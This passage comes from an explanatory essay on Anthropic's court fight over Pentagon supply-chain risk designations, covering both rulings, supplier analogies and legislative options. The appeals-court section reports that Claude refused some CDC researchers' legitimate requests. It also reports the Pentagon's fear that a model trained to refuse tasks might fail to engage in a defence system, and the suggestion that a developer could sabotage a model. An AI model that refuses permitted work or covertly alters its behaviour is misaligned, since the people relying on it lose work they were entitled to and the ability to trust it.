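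Better engineering would strengthen the surveillance objection. An agency might lawfully hold location records, camera footage and public posts for millions of people but have too few analysts to study it all. A reliable model could combine these records into a profile of each person. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. The Pentagon could reply that Congress should fix outdated laws. That is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't oblige a company to help in the meantime.

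Anthropic's technical and political objections overlapped somewhat. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. In an essay that January, Amodei had discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons as possible tools of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", so he had political as well as technical concerns about weapons.

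Anthropic and the Pentagon each have part of the evidence on Claude's reliability. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows its weapons and the conditions in which it will use them, and tests each version of Claude before deployment. Anthropic's technical knowledge also helps to explain what a model can do in surveillance, but it gives the company no special authority over how much privacy Americans should have.

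### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The court held that Congress meant the section to address covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms.

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude, or see what users ask, once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. The court found no basis for suspecting this, and noted that the Pentagon controls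 when it deploys a new model. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress, as the law requires, what less intrusive measures he had considered.

The court also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Those two positions could be consistent, since a buyer has most to fear from a supplier it can't do without. Michael's friendly email the day after the designation is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

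The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. When the same judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026). She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

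The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It cited the active military conflict and described the risk to Anthropic as financial and "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

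FASCSA is worded more broadly than Section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function and did not require a bad motive.

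The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

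The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Both are weak evidence about Claude Gov. The health researchers were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, the San Francisco court found that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, but it found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

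Katsas's general point is stronger than these examples. Training determines what a model will refuse, as OpenAI's results with its retrained security models showed, and a buyer can't learn every refusal in advance. But this applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. The law requires the Pentagon to find that a risk is significant and that less intrusive measures won't work, though the majority gave it wide latitude on both findings.

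Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
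|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the law requires bad intent | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Practical effect | Strikes down one designation and blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work |

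The courts' readings of the two laws are compatible. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The courts do conflict over the Constitution, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute. The district court's explanation fits the government-wide ban and the boycott better, since stopping the housing finance agency from using Claude does not make a missile system more reliable. The appeals court's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from defence work, which the Pentagon might have wanted even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

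On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers can't promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

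### Carmakers and reactor exporters after a sale

A carmaker normally has no say in how a customer uses a car. It has to fix safety defects, and it can warn that a pickup isn't built to carry a heavy gun, but it can't take the truck back from an army that mounts one. Governments decide whether the army may do so. Under the same arrangement, Anthropic could have told the Pentagon that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons and let it decide whether to use Claude for them.

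Conditions on a reactor's use continue after the sale, but the exporter's government negotiates them with the buyer's government, and international inspectors can check the nuclear material. The exporting country also keeps some influence if the buyer needs more fuel.

Anthropic's position was more like that of a country exporting a reactor than that of the company selling it, because Anthropic set conditions on use. But its buyer was its own government, and it had no inspectors and could not see the Pentagon's requests. Once the Pentagon had deployed Claude Gov, Anthropic had less technical control over it than Tesla has over a customer's car, which Tesla can change with a software update. Anthropic's remaining influence came mainly from the Pentagon's need for the next model, much as a reactor fuel supplier has influence because the buyer needs the next shipment.

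### What legislation could settle

Congress could decide most of the surveillance question by defining mass surveillance with AI and banning it. "Any lawful use" would then exclude it, and Anthropic would not need its own clause. Courts and congressional committees could also demand records that a supplier never sees. The law would still be difficult to enforce because much of the work is secret, but it would be easier to enforce than a contract term whose breach the supplier cannot detect.

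Legislation would settle less about weapons. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would make Claude's reliability in them irrelevant. If Congress instead allowed them subject to a safety standard, someone would have to find out whether a particular model met it. Suppose the standard allowed one serious error in 10,000 decisions. If *p* is the error rate and the model makes no errors in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that it meets the standard when:

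(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, *n* is about 30,000. The result applies only to situations like those tested, and an enemy will try to create different ones. The Pentagon could use the same method to measure how often Claude wrongly refuses an authorised order, which was its reliability concern.

The developer can help design such tests because it knows what went into the training and which failures it has already seen. A law could require it to disclose this, while the Pentagon ran the tests and took responsibility for deploying the model. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports might reveal failures that the tests had missed. Under a disclosure law, the developer would keep a duty to warn but would not need a veto over uses. It would still need to be free to decline a contract without the government designating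 it a security threat. Otherwise, it would have a reason to understate its doubts about its own model.
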